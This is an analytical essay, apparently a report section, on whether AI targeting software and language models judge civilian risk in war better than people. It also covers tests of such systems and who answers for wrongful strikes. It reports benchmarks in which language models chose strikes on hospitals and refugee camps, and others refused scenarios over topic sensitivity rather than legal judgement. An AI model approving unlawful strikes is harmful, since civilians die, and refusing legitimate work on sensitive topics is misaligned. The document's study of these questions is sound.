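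For the first three judgements, a fair test would give people and machines the same cases and score both against what investigators later established. Harm to civilians in Afghanistan fell when commanders changed their orders and training, so the people tested should have those improvements. Otherwise they would be too easy for a machine to beat. The cases must also include strikes that went well and targets that people rightly rejected, because a test built only from known disasters would make human judgement look worse than it is.

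Testers cannot score a program on the fourth judgement by its agreement with human experts, since a program that matched one expert exactly would contradict many others. They could still check that it allows fewer deaths for a less important target and that irrelevant details don't change its answer. But a program could pass both checks with a limit that most people would find appalling. Officers who disagree will at least set some limits too high and others too low, whereas a program used across a whole campaign would apply the same limit to every strike.

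## Tests of whether machines can judge the risk to civilians

Judging the risk to civilians involves at least four tasks: recognising the objects and people at a site, estimating who else is there, inferring from people's conduct whether they are civilians, and weighing the expected harm against the military advantage. A machine may do one of these well and another badly. For example, software that never mistakes a lorry for a tank may still be unable to tell whether the tank's crew have surrendered or how many people live nearby.

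People make mistakes at all four, as the Kabul strike showed, so a machine would not have to be perfect to save lives. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known advocate of this view.

### Arkin's case and the ethical governor

Arkin (2015) argues that robots may eventually follow the law of war more closely than human soldiers do. Armies have slaughtered civilians for millennia, and he doubts that people can be made to behave much better under the stress and pace of modern war. Robots do not need to protect themselves, so they could hold fire when unsure about a target. They would feel no anger, could carry better sensors and combine more information faster, and might avoid the scenario fulfilment that contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. Robots working beside soldiers could also report crimes.

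He wanted such weapons used only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, and only in intense wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. He also supported a moratorium until research had shown whether they would help. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he sees no fundamental scientific barrier to the goal but says it will not be reached soon for counterinsurgency. Kabul and Gaza therefore resemble the situations he excluded.

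To make a robot obey the law, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software placed between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It makes four checks:

1. Is the system certain enough of what the target is? People set the required level before the mission.
2. Would the attack break a prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals? A single violation blocks it.
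3. Does an order require the attack? If none does, the robot does not fire.
4. Which weapon and release point would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians, and is that harm acceptable for a target of this importance?

Arkin's team tested a prototype of the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

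These demonstrations show that software can apply rules to facts it is given. But the simulation supplied the most important fact, that the people were enemy fighters. The rule that protected the mourners depended on the cemetery's position on the map. If they had gathered at a private house, that rule would not have stopped the attack, even if all of them had been civilians.

The designers acknowledged that they assumed accurate identification. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objects that the governor depends entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. Past mistakes support his objection. The team in Kabul believed that Zemari Ahmadi was a militant, and the file on the school in Minab listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A governor given the same information could have approved both strikes.

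The fourth check relied on a table that the team had invented for the demonstration. The table allowed no civilian harm for the least important targets and a "high" level for the most important. The people who filled it in had therefore decided in advance how much harm was acceptable. Experts disagree widely about this, so two armies could load very different tables and both governors would still work as designed.

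Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use his design.

### Fear, anger and repeated mistakes

A drone has no life to protect, and its remote pilot is not in danger. Yet Lewis found that drones in Afghanistan harmed civilians far more often per engagement than crewed aircraft did, though their missions may have differed. This suggests that fear for oneself is not the main reason people attack civilians. The strike cell in Qatar feared for the troops at Kabul airport, and Captain Rogers had a crew to protect. A machine defending a ship or a convoy would face the same choice between firing and waiting, because waiting could still get people killed.

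Some people also hold their fire under pressure. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Houston Cantwell, a retired American general, recalls flying escort for an Army convoy in Afghanistan one night in 2010 when it came under fire from a town. The rules allowed him and his wingman to bomb the buildings, but they held off because they feared killing civilians and the enemy fire was doing little damage. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. One recollection proves little about pilots in general, but a comparison of people and machines that counted human atrocities and left out such decisions would be unfair to people.

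The people who set a machine's thresholds may feel anger even though the machine does not. Sharkey considers it misleading to praise robots for lacking fear or hunger, since a landmine and his washing machine lack them too. He is right about the language, but a program that led to fewer civilian deaths would be worth having whether or not anyone should call it humane.

His warning about errors is more important. When a machine fails, he writes, it can "go really wrong in a way that no human ever would". Machines can also repeat the same error. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a certain type of ambulance for a military truck, about ten will make the mistake, and a colleague may stop some of them. If 1,000 drones all run a program that has a 1 per cent chance of containing that flaw, the expected number of mistaken drones is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent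 chance that none will make the mistake and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will.

Engineers can correct a flaw in the program on every drone at once, which is much easier than retraining 1,000 soldiers. But somebody has to discover the flaw first, which is hard when the drones send back no data.

### Recognising objects and people

Military equipment is probably the easiest target for a machine to recognise. In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) wrote that existing systems could tell a tank from civilian cars and trucks, and that every ship has its own acoustic profile. He also suggested finding soldiers by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That method would also pick out armed police officers and farmers carrying hunting rifles.

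A weapon may identify its target correctly without detecting the risk to civilians. Sharkey gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles an area and dives at any radar it does not recognise as friendly. It cannot determine whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or is on the roof of a school.

Sharkey expected that machines might gain a limited ability to tell soldiers from civilians by sight within fifty years. Software has since become much better at labelling objects in pictures, and the American military uses it to do so in Maven. Accuracy in combat is harder to establish, because Patriot's record in Iraq is a small sample from an older system and neither Russia nor Ukraine seems to have published hit rates for its autonomous drones. A good score on test photographs would not establish accuracy in combat either, because smoke, poor light and camouflage can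 make the battlefield look quite different from the photographs.

### Searching for schools and clinics near a target

Some software estimates who may be near a target by looking for places where civilians gather. Palantir's engineers demonstrated one such tool, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, in 2025. It searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites. The search always includes the American military's No-Strike List of protected places, but the user chooses the other sources, the radius and the number of checks.

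The engineers acknowledged that the No-Strike List can be out of date. They hope to add phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid organisations, which staff rarely have time to search by hand. Another Palantir application uses AI to detect civilians who are in an area only briefly, and the user confirms or rejects each detection. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives no accuracy figures for either tool.

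The choice of radius strongly affects how many targets produce a warning. Suppose a city has five schools and clinics per square kilometre, scattered at random. A circle with a radius of 500 metres would contain at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for a radius of 100 metres. Staff might stop reading warnings that appeared for nearly every target, but with the smaller circle they would miss places that a large bomb could damage.

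The choice of data also matters. A search could have caught the mistake in Minab if it had included a current map that marked the school, but the military's own outdated record would not have helped. Phone locations might have revealed the teachers but seriously undercounted the children, since most primary school pupils presumably do not carry phones.

The Pentagon has developed its own tools, including a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. These search for civilians around a target, whereas the function that Palantir added after Minab looks for reasons to reject the target. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, reports the Pentagon's claim that the layer and an AI assistant reduced the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this figure, which measures speed, not how many schools the staff found.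 Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a law professor, worry that such tools may simply help the military strike faster.

A basic evaluation would not be difficult. Testers could collect 1,000 addresses, half of them schools and clinics, including some that had opened or moved in the past year. They would then count how many civilian sites the tool missed and how many warehouses it wrongly marked as schools.

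Such tools may be more useful in some wars than in others. David Deptula, a retired American general who supports them, does not expect them to be used against a Chinese invasion force crossing to Taiwan, because he thinks there would be thousands of targets, mostly far from civilians. A Pentagon official told the magazine that speed greatly increases the risk to civilians. If the official is right, an automatic search would be most valuable when nobody has time to search by hand.

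### Civilian status and surrender

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A man who does not belong to an armed group may therefore be a lawful target while he fires a rocket and a protected civilian once he has gone home. A photograph of a man at home cannot establish what he did earlier or whether he belongs to an armed group.

Sharkey objects that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian to put into code. He writes that the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and that Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. This objection is weaker now that newer programs learn from examples and can follow instructions in ordinary language. They still need facts that a camera may not show. A farmer clearing a ditch and a fighter burying a bomb may look the same from above, to a person as well as to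 a program. A program given the local farming calendar might even tell them apart better than a foreign soldier.

The closest thing to a public test of this task on real people is the Israeli military's reported check of several hundred names from Lavender. But the check was for affiliation with Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

Surrender is even harder for a machine to recognise. Sparrow points out that a robot would have to detect that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands, and that these signals vary between countries and types of unit. It would also have to judge intention, because soldiers may pretend to surrender and then attack. Soldiers could exploit a drone that spared everyone with raised hands by raising theirs until it had passed, then resuming fighting, but a drone programmed to ignore the gesture would kill people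 who were genuinely surrendering.

People also sometimes fail to recognise surrender, so one possible standard is that a robot should recognise it at least as well as human soldiers do. Sparrow calls that standard controversial and says we might well expect more of a machine. His doubts about whether machines can recognise surrender apply to roughly the next few decades, and he thinks an advanced enough machine could in principle learn to do it.

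### Language models in a simulated war

Most recent public tests of how AI handles the law of war have used large language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in an imaginary air war. Drinkall chose these models because their developers had links to American military programmes.

Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by copies of one model. Over 14 turns, each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber attacks and 15 kinds of strike. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, split equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. He counted strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, as breaches of the principle of distinction. He counted strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, separately because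 such strikes may be lawful.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on the average of three real attacks. The number was five for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. Strikes by LLaMA-3.1 averaged 28.4 expected casualties, and strikes by Gemini-2.5 averaged 17.6. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made no clear difference to how often the models struck civilian targets.

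A simulation contained up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Random choice would have produced about 42 such strikes per simulation. But the list labelled the targets as a "civilian hospital" or a "refugee camp", so the models did not have to identify them, and a competent officer should never choose to bomb a refugee camp.

Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged violence, because half the available actions were strikes. The same model also ran every country, so one aggressive copy could provoke five others. The casualty numbers are useful for comparing models but do not predict deaths in a real war. Drinkall did not test human officers in the simulation, so his results cannot show whether they would have done better.

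### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 written scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. It removed the names of countries and places, then asked each model to act as a commander and propose a plan. The compliance score measures how often a model proposed something lawful when it had an opportunity to break the law.

| Models | Compliance score | Scenarios refused |
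|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% | 2.9–5.1% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations, attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 per cent. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

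A score of 92 per cent is less reassuring when a plan has to satisfy several rules. Given three independent chances to break the law, a model with that score would avoid all three about 78 per cent of the time.

The three commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused scenarios with similar violence based on the former Soviet region. The refusals probably had more to do with the companies' rules on sensitive subjects than with good judgement about the law of war.

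Missing information also made the models' plans worse. Claude Opus 4.6's plans scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactical quality with full information, 0.74 with 40 per cent of it removed and 0.52 with 60 per cent removed. If a scenario left out information about civilians but gave troop numbers, models often compared the sizes of the two forces instead of addressing where the civilians were. When 40 per cent of the information was contradictory, Claude's score fell to 0.48. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the others, which resembles the scenario fulfilment that Arkin hoped machines would avoid. These scores cover target selection, resources, timing and the protection of the model's own troops, so they do not measure how many more laws the models broke.

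Asking models to reason first, using their built-in reasoning modes, raised their compliance scores by an average of 3.8 points. Li and colleagues suggest telling models to list three legal constraints before recommending a plan. This instruction would be easy to add, but their experiment did not test it.

A weapon without a radio link would have to run any language model on board, with less computing power. The researchers therefore compressed the small models to fit weaker hardware. The compliance score of one, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent, and the compressed model still took about 17 seconds per decision.

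Three military law experts wrote the scoring checklists, but three of the language models being tested applied them. These judges disagreed with human experts on 7 to 15 per cent of a sample of 27 cases. The published percentages imply that 14 of those cases were violations, and that Claude missed two of them and DeepSeek missed three. A majority vote should remove some of these errors, but the gap between the best and worst commercial models is only seven points, so the judges could still have affected the ranking. They are less likely to account for the much larger gap between the commercial and small models.

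The paper also says all the tests took place in January and February 2026, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 until March. Unless the researchers had early access, either the dates or the model's name must be wrong.

Developers have released newer models since both studies, and armed forces may use versions adapted for military work. The scores for LLaMA-3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not measure those systems, which could perform better or worse.

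### What a fair comparison needs

Neither benchmark tested people. To find out whether machines judge the risk to civilians better than people do, researchers would have to give both the same targets and the same information. If a program received live video and the analysts received a written summary, the result would mostly show that video is useful. The analysts should also have as much time as they would get at a real headquarters.

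Testers need cases with known outcomes, preferably ones that never reached the news. A language model's training data may include reports that the building in Minab was a school, so the model could recognise the case without examining the evidence. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but their more rigorous check worked only on open models.

Tests must also count both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected targets, because a program that rejects every target would otherwise get a perfect score. Rejecting lawful targets can also lead to deaths. Deptula says that restrictive rules once stopped the United States from attacking the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result.

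Suppose a test has 200 civilian sites and 800 lawful targets:

| Who decides | Civilian sites wrongly approved | Lawful targets wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 80 |
| Program with a strict threshold | 12 | 240 |
| Same program with a looser threshold | 26 | 80 |

With the strict threshold, the program looks safer than the people, but it also rejects three times as many lawful targets. Once testers adjust it to reject only 80 lawful targets, it approves more civilian sites than the people do. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 12 from the strict threshold, so a buyer should ask for results at several thresholds.

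The test also needs enough civilian sites. If people wrongly approve 20 per cent of them and a program wrongly approves 10 per cent, separate groups of about 200 sites each would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 2 and 1 per cent, each group would need about 2,300 sites.

Some test cases should come from places and conditions that neither the program nor the people have prepared for. Weapons are often used in situations their designers did not expect, as Patriot crews found in 2003. Testers could choose a city missing from the training data, change the season, and add camouflage or false reports. They should report these results separately, since a good average could hide very poor performance in one city.

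Finally, researchers should test people and the program working together, because separate scores can't predict how well they will perform as a team. The team may catch more mistakes than either would alone, or the people may defer to the program, as most of Holbrook and colleagues' participants did when a robot disagreed with them at random. The team's result would be most useful for decision-support systems, since armies say a person will approve each attack. For an autonomous weapon, testers would instead need to compare the program with the people who would otherwise choose the targets.

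No public study of targeting seems to meet all these conditions. Kahn and colleagues tested how people respond to advice, but controlled whether the advice was right or wrong. A pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues came closer because it compared the same experts with and without a working AI, but it was about tumour cells. Shoker and Dorsey say there is poor public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties. They want armed forces to test the whole arrangement, including the staff, software, chain of command and pace of work.

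Even a perfect score would not persuade every critic. *Robots and Respect*, another article by Sparrow, argues that the moral case against autonomous weapons is weaker than some critics claim but strong enough to support a ban. But the results would matter a great deal to people who mainly want fewer civilian deaths.

The Pentagon could assemble many of the cases from its strike records and investigations. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which developed the civilian layer for Maven, would be well suited to run the test, but its staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025.

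## Who answers for a strike when the decision rule cannot be examined

Even targeting software that tests well would sometimes pick the wrong people, and someone would then have to answer for the strike. That means explaining what they knew and intended, and accepting any blame they deserve. Both are difficult when a system is opaque, meaning that the people who use, review or investigate it cannot find out why it produced an output. Unreadable software is one cause, but secrecy and scattered records can make a strike just as hard to explain.

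### Unreadable models, secrecy and scattered knowledge

Some programs store their knowledge as written rules, so a programmer can find and correct a faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains that such a network contains no list of learned facts, so people can only give it test cases and watch what it does. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that experts may be unable to examine even a model they could understand in principle, because it has too many connections or its makers retrain it before anyone can finish a review.

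Investigators with full access to an unreadable model can still test it by removing one fact about a person at a time, such as membership of a WhatsApp group, and checking whether the score drops below the threshold. This works only if the army kept the version of the model and the data it was using on the day of the strike.

Armies have good reasons for secrecy. If militants knew that changing phones raised their scores, they would stop changing phones. Suppliers may also withhold test results to protect their business. However, secrecy can hide a rule that anyone could understand, such as an order to approve every man who scores above 80 as a target. Outsiders cannot examine that order if the army does not admit that it exists.

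Knowledge can also be scattered across an organisation without anyone hiding it. An American analyst had noted that the site in Minab had changed, but the note never reached the planners. One of +972's sources said that Lavender's training data included data on employees of a civilian ministry. An officer approving names from Lavender's list may never have heard this.

| Source of opacity | Reviewer cannot see | Commander cannot see | Investigator cannot see | Victim's family cannot see |
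|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable model | Which facts produced the score | When the model is likely to fail | Why it chose this target, except by experiment | The same, even if the army discloses everything |
| Secrecy | Test results that a supplier or another unit withholds | Faults the supplier has not disclosed | Most records, unless the army grants access | Usually, whether software played any part |
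| Scattered knowledge | Doubts recorded in another system | Which checks nobody made | Who knew what, until they have questioned everyone | Which office to ask |

Software that explained its scores would help with the first problem, but it would not declassify a report or connect two databases.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. In his example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions, whether written or implied, transfer control from the manufacturer to the user by letting the user know what to expect.

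A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings, and the building's owner had not chosen those settings either. If neither had enough control, it would be unfair to blame either of them, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines and concludes that morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap.

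His argument is strongest for machines that learn while in use, which many targeting programs may not do. If engineers stop training a model before they release it, testers can measure how often it fails, even if they cannot say why.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war and reaches a stricter conclusion. He imagines a drone that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own and not because of a fault. His argument runs as follows:

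1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous machine can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the machine chose the target and his orders did not determine its choice.
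4. The machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. Punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people would take seriously.
5. Nobody else is left to hold responsible, so using such weapons is unethical.

The first premise rests on respect for the dead. Sparrow argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The second and third depend on what "autonomous" means. If it only means unpredictable, Sparrow accepts that the commander takes responsibility for the risk, as with artillery. But Sparrow has in mind a machine with something like beliefs and goals, which would make real choices without being a moral agent. He compares it to a child soldier, who chooses whom to shoot but is too young to bear full responsibility.

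Most people blame adults who send children into battle, even if those adults did not choose each victim. They blame the adults for leaving the decision of whom to kill to someone unfit to make it, and a commander could deserve the same blame for leaving it to a machine.

Sparrow thought the weapons in use when he wrote were still similar enough to artillery for the commander to answer for them. The same seems true of a drone that looks for propane tanks. But he thinks a version of the problem also arises when a person makes the final decision but relies on an AI's description of the target. If the description is wrong, he asks whether the pilot who trusted it is still responsible. That question doesn't depend on machines having goals of their own, and it already applies to Lavender and Maven.

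### Replies to Sparrow

The most direct reply is that commanders answer for deploying a weapon whose behavior they cannot predict. They may not know which strike will go wrong, but if they know the weapon's error rate, they can estimate how many will. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not rule out an error in any particular case. He seems to dismiss them too quickly, since people accept responsibility for known risks all the time, for example when they drive fast past a school.

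A commander who launches a weapon whose decision rule cannot be examined is responsible for taking that risk, but not necessarily for each death. Suppose two officers launch the same well-tested weapon in the same conditions, and only one of them kills civilians. Their decisions were equally good or bad, so it would be odd to imprison one and promote the other. Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment is justified here. But if the weapon was badly tested, both officers deserve blame, even the one who killed no civilians.

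Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which someone of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This answers part of the complaint about fairness, because the person has agreed to the risk. It would also give a senior officer a strong reason to ask about testing before signing. However, nobody can agree in advance to be guilty of a crime they did not intend, so the penalty could be resignation or loss of rank, but probably not prison. The army would also have to record the person's name before the first strike, so that it could not choose a convenient volunteer afterwards.

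Another reply is that the state answers for the strike, whatever caused it. Crootof writes in *War Torts* (2016) that a weapon's lawfulness has never depended on whether an individual can be held accountable for what it does. A state can pay compensation, apologise and change its procedures. This may not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to take responsibility for the decision to kill, but it could help a family that has lost its only earner more than holding an individual accountable would.

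A strike can also leave nobody answerable when people make every decision, as in Kabul, where the Pentagon punished nobody. Sparrow accepts that some accidents leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result. The comparison with people therefore weakens his case only if machines do not make this result more common. No published figures show whether they do, because nobody tracks how often someone answers for a wrongful strike.

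### The operator as crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

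Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. The managers also knew that the plant's filters kept clogging and chose not to shut down the reactor to fix them.

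Elish argues that other people had shaped what the operators could see and do. She does not claim that the operators made no mistakes, and the accident would have been much smaller if they had left the pumps running. A fair inquiry would ask what the operator knew, what options they had and how long they had to choose.

The military cases support her only in part, since the armed forces did not formally punish the Vincennes crew or the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18. Her evidence is mostly about news coverage and public opinion, where someone can be blamed without being punished by a tribunal. The early accounts of Minab fit her pattern better, since unnamed officials said that staff had relied too much on Maven, while Maven's supplier denied responsibility.

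Software can make people feel less responsible than they are. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro call this a "moral buffer" in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (2026). An analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds may feel that the program chose it, while an investigator may find only the analyst's name on the approval. The officer who decided that 20 seconds was enough could then escape notice.

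### What each legal route requires

| Route | What someone has to show | What opacity can hide |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes trial | A person acted with intent or, under some rules, recklessly | What the accused knew about the software's faults |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime, and a superior who controled them knew or had reason to know and failed to act | Warnings held by another unit or a supplier |
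| State responsibility | The state's forces carried out the act, and it broke international law | Whose weapon it was, and what checks were feasible |
| Suit against a supplier | A defect caused the harm, and no immunity applies | Test results, contracts and specifications |
| Military discipline | Someone broke an order or was careless | The evidence and often the penalty, from everyone outside the military |

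A war crimes court examines a person's state of mind, not a program's inner workings. Crootof reports that, under the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, a person is reckless if they accept that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Someone who recklessly sends into a city an autonomous weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones could therefore be prosecuted even if nobody can explain why it fired a particular shot. The prosecutor would mainly need test reports, warnings and messages, so secrecy about these records may obstruct the case more than an unreadable model does.

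The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, generally demands more. Under Article 30, the accused must mean to cause a consequence or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who knew only that civilians might die may lack the required knowledge. The court also needs jurisdiction. Ukraine has joined the court, so it could in principle try someone for the Zaporizhzhia attack, but neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

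Command responsibility covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish the crimes of people under their effective control. Crootof points out that with an autonomous weapon there may be no such crime, because the machine cannot commit one and the people around it may not have acted intentionally or recklessly. The law is also unclear about what should put a commander on notice. International judges have required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, but an attack on an ambulance by one drone could count as a warning about that drone alone, every drone of that model or every drone running the same software.

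Decision-support systems fit the doctrine of command responsibility better because the subordinates are people. But an analyst who honestly believed a wrong label may have committed no crime, and the superior then cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. Prosecutors would have to show that the superior's own orders were criminal, for example by proving that he knew the reviews were worthless and demanded more strikes anyway.

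Some lawyers would close these gaps by making negligence a crime. Crootof objects that this would be unjust to people who neither intended the harm nor accepted the risk of it, and that it could weaken a system of criminal law that took almost seventy years to build. Her objection is less persuasive when someone deliberately avoided learning about the risk, such as an officer who refuses to read a test report because it might contain bad news.

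State responsibility avoids the question of guilt. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon's actions are attributable to the state that fields it, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a missile or to a soldier. Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, traces the duty to make reparation for an unlawful act to a 1928 judgment and to treaties of 1907 and 1977. But someone must show that the act was unlawful. If a state claims that it did everything feasible to verify a target and keeps its files closed, a victim can do little to prove otherwise. There may also be no court that will hear the case.

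Suing the supplier is harder still, at least in the United States. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the American government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the claims because they arose from combat. Outside combat, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects a military supplier from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. This test would be difficult to apply to a learned model, because a model that mistook one school for a barracks might still have met a specification of 90 per cent accuracy. Crootof also notes that American courts presume that the law allowing foreigners to sue over breaches of international law does not cover harm abroad unless the case is connected strongly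 enough to the United States.

Military discipline requires the least proof. The ICRC's commentary says that failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment, even when it falls short of a war crime. Failing to check a target file fits this description well. But the army decides whether to discipline anyone, and the people who set a reckless pace may also judge whether a junior officer was careless.

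### Kunduz, 2015

The 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, did not involve AI, but it shows how far discipline goes when no one is prosecuted. On 3 October, an American AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given the American military the hospital's coordinates a few days earlier.

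Centcom published a redacted report the following April. It found that the crew had meant to attack a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing, and a communications failure kept them from receiving updates. When the coordinates led them to an open field, they looked for a large building that matched the description they had heard and found the hospital. The hospital was on the no-strike list, which the crew did not have. MSF phoned American officers during the attack, but headquarters did not understand the mistake until after the gunship had stopped firing.

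The report concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people, one of them a general, with penalties such as reprimands and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who then led Centcom, said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Crootof describes a broader test, under which recklessness can be enough. No court has ruled on whether anyone at Kunduz was reckless.

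MSF wanted the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under Additional Protocol I, to investigate. The commission needs the consent of the states involved, and neither the United States nor Afghanistan gave it.

Investigators could work out what happened at Kunduz within months, without having to interpret a neural network. One office had the coordinates and the crew did not, but the account could still be put together. The investigation led to a detailed report and career penalties, but no trial. A ban on software whose decisions cannot be examined would return armies to roughly this standard of accountability, which is low but higher than what the families in Minab have received so far.

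### Would explainable software restore accountability?

The cases in Zaporizhzhia and Minab show that readable software is not enough to ensure accountability, although some argue that software able to explain its choices would let investigators trace each mistake to the person responsible. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officials say they could read the drone's code, yet no Russian has answered for the deaths. In Minab, unnamed officials traced the error to an outdated database entry, and the main obstacle to accountability is that the Pentagon has not published the inquiry. Two cases cannot show how often opaque software prevents accountability.

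Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, reach a similar conclusion about the American and Israeli systems. They argue that incentives, politics and the organisation of review have done more to make human oversight nominal than the technical problems, which designers can often manage. This fits the Israeli officers' account that they could have looked at the evidence behind a name but no longer had to.

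Küsters and Conradie also write that it looks increasingly certain that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school in Minab as a target. If they are right, an unreadable model did play a part in the targeting, but they cite only a Substack post and a newspaper article. Claude would probably also have been working from the same outdated entry, so its explanation might have been only that the file listed a Revolutionary Guard facility.

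Explanations could still be useful before a strike. If Lavender had shown an officer that a man's score depended mostly on a phone, the officer could have asked whether the man still had it. But the original evidence is often more useful. Wood and Rebera give the example of a program that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A reviewer who watches the video can see that the man has no weapon, without knowing why the program made the mistake. A generated explanation can also sound plausible but be wrong about what the model used.

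An explanation on the screen would also make it harder for the officer who approved a strike to claim ignorance later. If the screen showed that a file was nine years old, the officer could not say that nobody had told him. Some commanders may therefore have their own reasons to prefer software that explains less.

### Logs, recorded reasons and outside investigators

The Vincennes inquiry shows the value of a log, because the ship's tapes corrected the crew's memories. A useful log for targeting software would record the program's version, the data it received, its output, the threshold, and what the reviewer opened and for how long. An autonomous drone usually destroys itself, so before launch the unit would have to save a copy of the drone's software and target list and record the search area. These records would show what the operators had permitted, but not what the drone's sensors detected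 at the end.

Armies could edit or delete such logs. As a safeguard, they could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's file, a short code calculated from its contents. The outside body could not learn anything about the targets from the code, but the code would no longer match if anyone changed the log. The army could still refuse to hand the log over.

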